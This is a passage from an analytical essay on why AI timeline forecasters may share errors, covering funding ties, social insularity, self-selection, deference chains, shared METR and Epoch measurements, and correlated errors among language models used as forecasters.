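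Money from outside effective altruism has caused Epoch more visible trouble. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and was then the only AI company with access to them. Epoch AI's *What Is Epoch?* accepts that this access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models and calls Epoch's handling of the disclosure a mistake. Epoch has also done paid work for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. Company money is therefore not an obvious solution to dependence on philanthropists. A donor who fears AI, a company that sells it and a shareholder in that company might all welcome a forecast of rapid progress, though for different reasons.

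No funder changed anyone's forecast in these cases, and some of the grants supported work that included people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid FRI $150,000 specifically to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI. Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project, and says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. Funding seems more likely to narrow the range of questions and participants than to produce dishonest answers, and careful answers can't correct for a narrow range of questions.

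### Friends, colleagues and cities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers living and working "in the same handful of buildings" in a few cities, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The article reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles only live with, date and talk online to people in those circles. The main organisation it uses as an example is METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving when the article came out.

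Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. This makes the criticism a little more credible, since Transformer had some reason to keep quiet, and it is a small counterexample to the idea that grant recipients can't criticise their funders. It also means one of the more detailed accounts of the network's insularity comes from inside the same funding network.

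The article is mostly about AI safety research, and its evidence of harm concerns the choice of research topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Other critics worry that a tight-knit set of authors who expect AGI soon will read too much into signs of scheming by AI systems. If members of a community can persuade each other to favor a research topic, they could presumably also persuade each other of a date for AGI, but the article gives no example of this.

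Funding figures for the whole AI safety field can also be a poor guide to how forecasting groups are funded. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million from Longview and $30 million from Macroscopic. Its projections for 2026 are $1 billion, $350 million and $100 million respectively, plus $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share of these four funders' spending would fall from about 82% to 59%. That would be a substantial change for AI safety research, but Epoch became more dependent on Coefficient Giving in the same year, and the AI Futures Project never depended on it much.

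The people who forecast on public sites may not belong to this social world at all. Sentinel's head guesses that the forecasting community has between 5,000 and 100,000 members, depending on who counts as a member, and describes them as older, less altruistic and "more mercenary" than effective altruists. If that is right, the grants to Metaculus show who keeps the website running but are much weaker evidence of its users' assumptions.

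### In defence of a small field

Small expert fields are usually close-knit. Transformer concedes that AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so it would be surprising if they didn't know each other. Academics also marry each other often enough that the difficulty couples have finding jobs in the same place has a name, the "two-body problem". Showing that AI forecasters are unusually connected would require comparing them with another group, such as economists who forecast inflation or epidemiologists, and neither Transformer nor Ahmed and colleagues make such a comparison.

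Close ties also make criticism faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading AI systems have changed. On LessWrong, an author can get detailed objections within days. When the blogger titotal complained that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* had very little empirical validation, the team replied at length. They agreed that more validation would be valuable but said it was not yet feasible for a model with so many relevant factors, and they defended using judgement to adjust some of the model's input estimates.

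Colleagues can give useful criticism quickly, where a journal might take a year. But their criticism tends to find mistakes in reasoning and is less good at finding mistakes in premises they all accept. According to Transformer, the AI researcher David Krueger asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues, and one common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, so working on alignment for a living is not enough to join.

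There is some evidence that alignment research is discussed a lot but rarely checked by outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. The study was a very small pilot with a single coder, and the true rate of outside checking could be as high as about 28%. It also covered research papers rather than forecasts, which events eventually check even if nobody outside the community does.

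Job and grant records are most useful for identifying how forecasters might come to share errors, and so whose errors to compare. The comparison itself requires scored forecasts. If a shared funder makes forecasters err together, Epoch's errors should resemble those of FRI's panels more than those of the AI Futures Project. If friends and offices matter more, people at METR and the AI Futures Project, who work in the same city but have different funders, should make the most similar errors. If neither matters, the groups' errors should resemble each other about as much as they resemble those of a bank's economists answering the same questions.

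## Who chooses to become an AI forecaster

AI forecasters may have been alike before they joined the field, though sharing friends, funders and offices could make them more so. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to study it than people who think it is a century away. Employers may then prefer applicants who share their concerns. People who think AGI is near and dangerous also work harder to find and spread arguments for their view than their opponents do to find arguments against it, which skews the selection of arguments that everybody else hears.

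### What self-selection does to a group's dates

Imagine a large population in which each person has a median date for AGI. The dates are normally distributed around 2050, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Only people whose date is earlier than 2050 become forecasters, and they learn nothing new about AI by joining.

The joiners' dates form the left half of a bell curve that peaks at 2050 and has a standard deviation, σ, of 15 years. The average of that half is σ√(2/π), or about 12 years, before the peak, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − 2/π), or about 9 years. The joiners' average date is therefore 2038. They expect AGI earlier than the population does and agree with each other more, as if they had all seen some persuasive piece of evidence. If AGI arrives in 2050, they share a bias of 12 years.

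Real filters are probably more gradual. Suppose instead that a person's chance of joining is small but doubles for every ten years earlier that they expect AGI. The joiners' average forecast is then about 2034, but their standard deviation is still 15 years. (This filter shifts a bell curve by its variance times the growth rate, here 225 × ln 2/10, without changing its width.) So forecasters could disagree with each other as much as the public does and still be far too early as a group because of who joined.

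Now suppose that people join because they know a lot about AI, whatever date they expect. Half the population has studied the subject, and their dates average 2038 with a standard deviation of 9 years. The other half has not, and their dates average 2062 with the same standard deviation. The whole population's dates still average 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, though they no longer form a single bell curve. If the informed half become forecasters, their dates will again average 2038 with a standard deviation of 9 years. But if AGI arrives in 2038, their average will be right and the population's will be 12 years too late.

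Nobody could distinguish these two stories using only the average and spread of the forecasters' dates. It would help to know what the forecasters expected before they took up the subject, or what randomly chosen people would conclude if somebody paid them to study it for a year.

### Two decades between neighbouring fields

An older analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, tried to estimate the size of the effect from public predictions of human-level AI. The data came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. People who worked specifically on AGI typically named dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn named earlier dates than people outside the field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at about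 five years for the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty for the least optimistic. The samples were small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everyone else.

AI Impacts concluded that expert predictions were probably too early, perhaps by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter AI and the greatest optimists to work on AGI. There was a further filter between holding an opinion and publishing it. People who volunteered predictions had shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly, according to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

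The analysis included a caveat that expertise is hard to rule out as the cause of these gaps, and this caveat looks more important now. The median prediction in the collection put human-level AI in the 2030s. If that is about right, the AGI researchers will probably have been closer to the truth than their more numerous colleagues, and the people whom AI Impacts considered less biased will account for most of the error. Todd's comparison of recent forecasts points the same way.

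### A survey of AI safety leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to let their answers be public. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopts it. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

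One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polled them, and then presented these figures as the views of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent. This is a fair answer about the memos, but it doesn't address how the attendees were chosen.

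The blogger titotal pointed out that some selection happens long before anyone is invited to a summit on existential security. People who think AGI is very far away seldom become AI safety leaders, and those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and probably wouldn't attend such a summit. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar point about surveys of safety researchers at AI companies, comparing them to surveys of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Most of those specialists believe in God, but it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that most philosophers do.

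A broader sample gives later dates, although it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from selection. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The equivalent date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, the two questions should have had similar answers, since an occupation is just a complicated task. The change of wording therefore moved the researchers' answer by 69 years, compared with a gap of only 14 years between the summit's 2033 and the researchers' 2047. The summit survey also came more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress.

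### Hiring for views, or for conduct

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, a startup that makes training data and simulated workplaces to help AI automate the whole economy. The startup prompted Chris Leong, who writes as casebash, to suggest more careful hiring. Leong accepted that forecasting groups need people with varied views to counter bias, but thought this fails if those who worry less about AI then use what they have learned to profit from speeding it up.

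Another participant in casebash's thread asked how a group could forecast AGI well if it hired only people committed to short timelines, since its forecasts would just reflect the views it had selected for. The participant said one of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away, a useful view to have in a field preoccupied with the near term. Leong replied that the proposal was never to hire only believers in short timelines. Someone else observed that a person can expect AGI to arrive late, or have no firm view, and still not want to hurry it.

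Leong then endorsed a compromise drafted by ChatGPT. Forecasting groups would hire people with any beliefs about AGI but enforce strict norms against certain conduct, such as leaving to start a company that accelerates AI. The critic answered that such a norm would be pointless unless it was strong enough to prevent the startup, and that a norm that strong would put off nonconformists and so select for conformity anyway.

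The critic seems to be right about the direction of the effect. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are logically separate from attitudes to acceleration, but the two are likely to go together, because someone who thinks AGI is 35 years away has less reason to fear a company that automates office work today. A rule about conduct would then tend to remove people who expect AGI late from a forecasting team, even if the rule didn't mention dates. How many it would remove is unknown, and the filter does not seem to have been strict at Epoch. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote during the Mechanize dispute of having become more sceptical about AI risk. Epoch has also drawn on people with good forecasting records, including a lawyer who got involved by being among the best forecasters on Metaculus. That route rewards accuracy more than shared beliefs.

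Departures can also skew a group's views. In Leong's thread, Derek Shiller worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds. If a forecaster who predicts later dates than their colleagues leaves for a startup, the group's average forecast becomes earlier, even if the group hired without bias.

In February 2026 Leong called for a second organisation like Epoch that people could trust with insights that might help AI developers. Leong thought its staff would need a proper sense of responsibility but not uniform views. An Epoch employee replied that METR, the AI Futures Project and several others already did overlapping work, and that more competitors would be welcome. Another organisation would add an independent check only if its idea of responsibility did not exclude people who think faster AI progress is good.

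### Which arguments people hear

Even someone who never applies for a job in the field will hear a selection of the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this can happen without dishonesty. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find them unconvincing lose interest, and the others stay for the next round. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim.

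Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the others. Anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Out of 1,000 people who start, 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. Whether or not the claim is true, 80% of those who heard the entire case believe it, but only 33% would have accepted every step if all 1,000 had heard the entire case. The believers can also correctly say that most people who considered any given sceptic's objection found it unpersuasive.

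An implausible first step can make the later steps of an argument look stronger than they are. If only 20% of 1,000 people accept the first of five steps, 800 potential critics leave before examining the other four. The blogger 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, compares this to email scams that begin with an absurd story so that anyone likely to see through the rest gives up early.

Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied that the critics' answers are themselves evidence. Over about four years, Raemon read replies from critics such as the economist Robin Hanson, thought they had missed the main points, and became more worried about AI as a result. Noosphere89 agreed that bad counterarguments are some evidence, but thought that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from arguments in general. A weak rebuttal could mean that the claim is hard to refute, or that the people who could have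 refuted it didn't think it was worth their time.

People who believe AI is dangerous sometimes collect the arguments against their own view. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed and classified the reasons people give for doubting that AI is dangerous, then suggested ways to reduce such doubts among AI researchers. Such a survey is useful, but someone who disagrees with the arguments has little incentive to improve them.

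### Sempere and Bensinger on social pressure

Nuño Sempere, who now heads Sentinel, made the best-known version of this complaint about AI risk in 2023. Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI would be dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against. A colleague from Sempere's forecasting group compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded newcomer may think the defenders have won the debate. The colleague added that biologists once built up a similar set of answers to creationists, and the biologists were right. So when one side has put much more effort into its arguments, winning the debate is weaker evidence that it is right, though the imbalance doesn't show that it is wrong.

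Sempere also suspected that social pressure influenced people's views. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and Sempere thought local leaders treated short timelines and high risk as the rational conclusions. People away from their usual surroundings are more receptive to false ideas as well as true ones. Sempere put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and gave a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. Progress since 2023 makes the 40% figure look too low, so discounting the community's arguments may have made Sempere's forecasts less accurate.

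Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied that social pressure in the wider world mostly discourages people from worrying that AI could kill everyone. The idea sounds like science fiction, academics risk looking foolish if they take it up, and machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to call their work safe. These researchers also far outnumber people who work on existential risk, and they are the experts the public would consult. Within effective altruism, Bensinger thought the comfortable position in 2023 was a medium probability of doom, high enough to agree with the main funders but lower than MIRI's.

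Bensinger also cited MIRI's history as evidence that incentives don't explain its pessimism. The institute was founded to build AGI as fast as possible, and changed course when its founder decided AGI was dangerous. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving within a few years because MIRI had become too gloomy. Bensinger thought anyone could look up the main arguments after decades of debate and judge them directly. Sempere answered that the community as a whole could have the problem even if every member was sincere, and that filtered arguments should carry less weight unless they were very strong, such as a mathematical proof or direct observation of AI progress.

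Both accounts of social pressure could be accurate, because they describe different people. A professor of machine learning and a young rationalist who has just moved to Berkeley feel different pressures, and these won't cancel out in a set of forecasts that comes mostly from people like the rationalist. The best evidence would be a record of what the same people believed before and after they moved, but neither writer had one. The exchange was mainly about the chance of disaster, and Bensinger considered timelines much more uncertain.

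Funders can pay for arguments that the community doesn't produce on its own. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI in 2023, and some readers of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* thought the winning essays made the funder look less worried about AI than before. One was upset by this, but another assumed the judges had rewarded good, original arguments. A prize is a weaker incentive than a career, but this one at least went to work that some of the funder's natural allies disliked.

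### Selection among the sceptics

In the first example above, the people who don't become forecasters are a selected group too. If everyone with a date before 2050 joins, the rest have an average date of 2062 and a standard deviation of 9 years. Their average is 24 years later than the forecasters', and they agree with each other just as closely, even though both groups have the same evidence. If only one in fifty of the eligible people joins, the average for the rest stays close to 2050. This is why AI Impacts assigned most of the bias to the smaller, selected groups.

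The sceptics whose forecasts get attention are a selected group too. A superforecaster who became seriously worried about AI might well have gone to work on AI safety, and the remaining superforecasters would then be less worried on average than the original group. Employees of AI companies have money and status at stake in the belief that their products are safe. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the sceptics in its 2023 study because they disagreed with the worried group, so the distance between the two groups doesn't measure how far apart typical experts are.

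People sampled from an unrelated profession may have been selected in much the same way as AI forecasters. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. This may not be independent support for short timelines, because 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute's partner on the project, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped to fund the work.

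## Whom forecasters defer to and which data they share

Forecasters can also grow more alike by working from the same few measurements or by deferring to each other, which means adopting another person's forecast, wholly or partly, instead of forming one's own. A published date seldom reveals deference, since "median 2035" looks the same whether the forecaster spent a year on the question or heard the number from a friend.

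### The deference survey of 2022

In October 2022 Sam Clarke of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did. They named the people or sources they deferred to most, second most and third most, and could name themselves.

Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Scoring first, second and third choices as three, two and one points changed the order slightly but not these tiers. Respondents mostly trusted individuals who had published long arguments, and one commenter was surprised by how few people named Metaculus or the large surveys of AI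 researchers.

Clarke and a colleague, mccaffary, then grouped some of the names. In *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary explains that certain people had highly correlated views because they had written reports together or kept expressing similar opinions in public. The "Open Philanthropy cluster" consisted of Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. The "MIRI cluster" consisted of Yudkowsky and MIRI itself. Three of the five people at the top of the list were therefore in the Open Philanthropy cluster. Clarke and mccaffary judged whose views were similar, but nobody had compared those people's errors.

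The survey almost certainly understates how concentrated the influence was. Some respondents named people lower on the list who may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky, which the survey couldn't record. Some may also have answered "myself" because it was flattering. One respondent who thought they might have given that answer later admitted that they really just had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They felt Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to them.

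The respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not represent even the users of the two forums, and their rankings of three names don't show how much weight they gave each one. According to one commenter, Epoch AI weighted its sources differently, giving more weight to Metaculus and a forecasting group called Samotsvety and less to Cotra. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The 2026 poll of AI safety leaders asked about dates, risks and spending priorities, so it can't show whose dates the leaders had adopted.

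### From Cotra to METR and back

Anyone who named Cotra in 2022 and kept deferring to Cotra would have come to rely indirectly on other people. In a later forum comment, Cotra said that on timelines they deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and to similar people at METR and Redwood. Cotra explained that these people understood the important conceptual arguments just as deeply and had much more hands-on experience with the newest AI systems, which Cotra still didn't use regularly at work.

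In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt relied partly on METR's data, judging the pace of progress by how quickly METR's time horizon was doubling. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. So a forum user could defer to Cotra, who deferred to Greenblatt, who was working from METR's measurements.

Greenblatt also influenced the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated how fast AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested it was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. Deferring to them made this forecast later, and within three months METR's figures for Anthropic showed faster progress than the model had predicted.

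The acknowledgements of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* list Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment among the people who commented on or discussed it. When METR published its report on Anthropic, Cotra (2026) interpreted it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with modelling help from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Cotra had joined METR by then but hadn't worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. Kokotajlo, Lifland and four colleagues published their own interpretation four days later.

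Acknowledgements show that people talked, but not that they copied each other, and a colleague's comments may well have removed mistakes. Talking also didn't automatically make people favor early dates. The Redwood post, for example, gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true. But someone who consults Cotra, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo for three separate opinions is consulting people who read each other's drafts.

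### Reporting an independent view separately

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), which accompanied Clarke's survey, suggested that people who lack the time to form their own view should say whom they defer to, and how, instead of just giving a year. Clarke suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent when all the knowledge behind them came from perhaps ten people. Under the proposal, "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" would be a perfectly good answer, and so would admitting to not knowing whom to trust.

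One commenter on the proposal recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain level. When the commenter asked why, they cited smart people they trusted. The commenter talked to a couple of them and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were therefore a single well-informed prediction, which came true about a year later.

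Under a more demanding version of the proposal, forecasters report two forecasts. An "independent impression" is what a forecaster believes based on evidence and arguments. An "all-things-considered" belief also takes into account what other people think and how reliable they are. When forming an independent impression, forecasters can adopt anyone's argument if it persuades them, but they don't adjust their view merely because someone trustworthy disagrees.

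Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have independent impressions of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for the arrival of AGI. Ana speaks first and says 2030. Ben averages Ana's date with his own and says 2035. Cleo hears both, averages 2030, 2035 and 2050, and says 2038. A listener who averages the three announcements gets 2034, although the average of the three impressions is 2040. Ana's impression has two-thirds of the weight in the listener's answer, Ben's has two-ninths and Cleo's has one-ninth, only because of the order in which they spoke. The announcements also span eight years instead of 20, so the three seem to agree more than they do. If each had announced their own impression, a listener could have given all three equal weight.

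An adjusted number can even move a listener's forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a listener who gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance hears an expert say 25% and goes lower. The expert may have started at 10% and risen to 25% after seeing evidence that the listener hasn't seen. That evidence tripled the expert's odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. If the listener has no reason to prefer the expert's starting point, it should triple the listener's odds too, raising the 50% to 75%.

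A forecast adjusted for other people's views is usually the better guide to a personal decision, such as whether to abandon a doctorate, while an independent impression is more useful to someone combining many forecasts. The two are difficult to keep apart. One forum user reports probabilities close to their unadjusted view to avoid "deference cascades", but concedes that this view came from talking to a wide range of people. Another points out that accepting someone's technical reasons can be a hidden form of deference, because that person has chosen which reasons to pass on.

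Forecasters can still disclose specific influences. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project listed its reasons for moving its dates earlier. One was that some respected researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner. The project gave this reason little weight and noted that many other researchers disagreed. A reader who has already counted those researchers' views can ignore that part of the update.

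### One measurement in several forecasts

Even forecasters who never defer to each other often use the same sources: METR's time horizons and its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, Epoch AI's data on computing power and test scores, estimates by AI companies' staff, and a few published timeline models.

The time horizon is probably the most widely used of these. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that started from METR's trend and put the best model's time horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

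METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, and the new version showed faster growth. The AI Futures Project cited this revision as one reason for changing its forecasts, along with results for new models and how impressive it found Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, treated the faster trend as a sign that AGI might be about three years away. Part of this shared shift came from METR's new task set rather than from changes in AI.

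The simplest way to turn a time horizon into a date is to count how many doublings remain before it reaches some threshold:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Three forecasters could choose different thresholds for AGI but all start from a horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so their shared starting point could have been much too high. The recent doubling time could also have been a temporary speedup, with the horizon doubling every seven months over the long run.

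| Threshold for AGI | Months remaining | If the horizon is really 5.3 hours | If it really doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 30 | 34 | 52 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 36 | 41 | 63 |

The error in the current horizon makes every forecast about five months too early and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The error in the doubling time causes larger errors in forecasts that use higher thresholds, which people who consider themselves cautious tend to choose.

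METR's staff have openly acknowledged these problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and added that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. It also warned that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate, about which there is little data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

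A source that many forecasters share can still be right. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* complained that believers in short timelines were relying on METR's original study to justify them. Some of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that their predictions did not rest mainly on it, and the critic added a note in 2026 conceding the mistake. Other measures also provided support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

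METR's randomised trials of programmers probably err in the opposite direction. METR (2026) said that its follow-up trial had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. The true benefit was therefore probably larger than the raw data showed. Kokotajlo used a figure from METR's trials as a rough lower limit on AI's boost to programmers, which is sensible because the figure is probably too low. A forecaster who took it as a best estimate would predict dates that were too late.

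### How an error grows as forecasters pass it on

The report on Anthropic that moved so many timelines in November 2026 used a version of an index that Epoch AI created by combining scores on many tests. Anthropic made the version internally, and METR used it to estimate how much progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's main estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

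METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase above the normal pace. That makes the AI-driven speed-up about 1.7 if the total is 1.9, but only 1.3 if the total is 1.4. All forecasts that start from METR's estimate would change together.

Cotra's interpretation shows how the error could grow. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on better algorithms. If capabilities advance twice as fast with no extra growth in computing power, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimated two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, speeding up improvement through labour alone requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast, and Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find.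 If algorithms were really improving only 1.5 times as fast, researchers would have to work 2.25 times as fast, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. This lends that figure some support, but Lifland and colleagues, who also extrapolated from staff estimates, cautioned that these might be too optimistic. Outsiders can't settle the matter by rereading the evidence, because METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report nevertheless "updated many towards shorter timelines".

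Published models can spread mistakes in the same way. Anyone can enter their own numbers into the AI Futures Project's model on its website, but everyone who does so uses the same underlying structure. Until the summer of 2026, the model left out the time needed to retrain an AI system after inventing a better algorithm. This made its intelligence explosions somewhat too fast, and none of the numbers users could change was designed to correct for it.

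The same thing can happen within one person's forecasts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and AI revenue, gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. But the three methods fed into one model, and Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all of them. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views when choosing such numbers.

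### Good methods in common

Two people can apply Bayes's rule correctly and still make the same mistake if they start from the same beliefs and judge the evidence the same way.

Forecasters often start from a published consensus and move away from it only as far as the evidence seems to justify. Suppose everyone starts from a consensus of 2045 and moves 60% of the way towards the date their own evidence suggests. If AGI arrives in 2030 and their evidence is right on average, this caution will make their average forecast 2036, six years too late. A shared distrust of outsiders can also shift a whole group's forecasts. One commenter on the deference proposal suggested that people in AI safety may respond to a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus by expecting AGI sooner than they otherwise would.

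These habits can also be useful. Starting from a consensus protects people from overreacting to weak evidence, and people can agree because they all use a correct method, as they do in long division. A shared method can improve each person's forecasts while making their errors more correlated, so it may help the average of a small group but hurt that of a large one. Suppose five forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten years. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 4.5 years. If they all adopt a better method, the standard deviation of each person's errors might fall to four years, but with a correlation of 0.8 between them. By the formula for dependent sources, the five are now worth only 1.2 independent forecasters, yet the standard deviation for their average falls to 3.7 years. With fifty forecasters, that figure would be 1.4 years for the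 original independent errors and 3.6 years for the better method.

### AI systems as a common adviser

Forecasters can now also ask a language model for a second opinion. If many of them consult models that make the same mistakes, their own errors could become more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this with 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters each. The questions covered geopolitics, economics, health, society, technology and science, so the study is not specifically about AI forecasts.

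Spiro gave each question's title and background to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a probability. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, Spiro calculated each model's signed errors. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At their average of 0.77, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some models might have seen the answers in training, so Spiro also removed 154 questions on which all three had been extremely confident and right. The average correlation was then 0.78.

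Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise", which is a stronger claim than the correlation can support. On a yes-or-no question, any two forecasters' errors always have the same sign, because every probability is too high if the answer is no and too low if it is yes. If two programs picked probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 50%, for events as unpredictable as a coin toss, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, but those come from earlier research. A fairer test would calculate the correlation between individual people on the same 568 questions. The models' average errors are better evidence of a common fault, because all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

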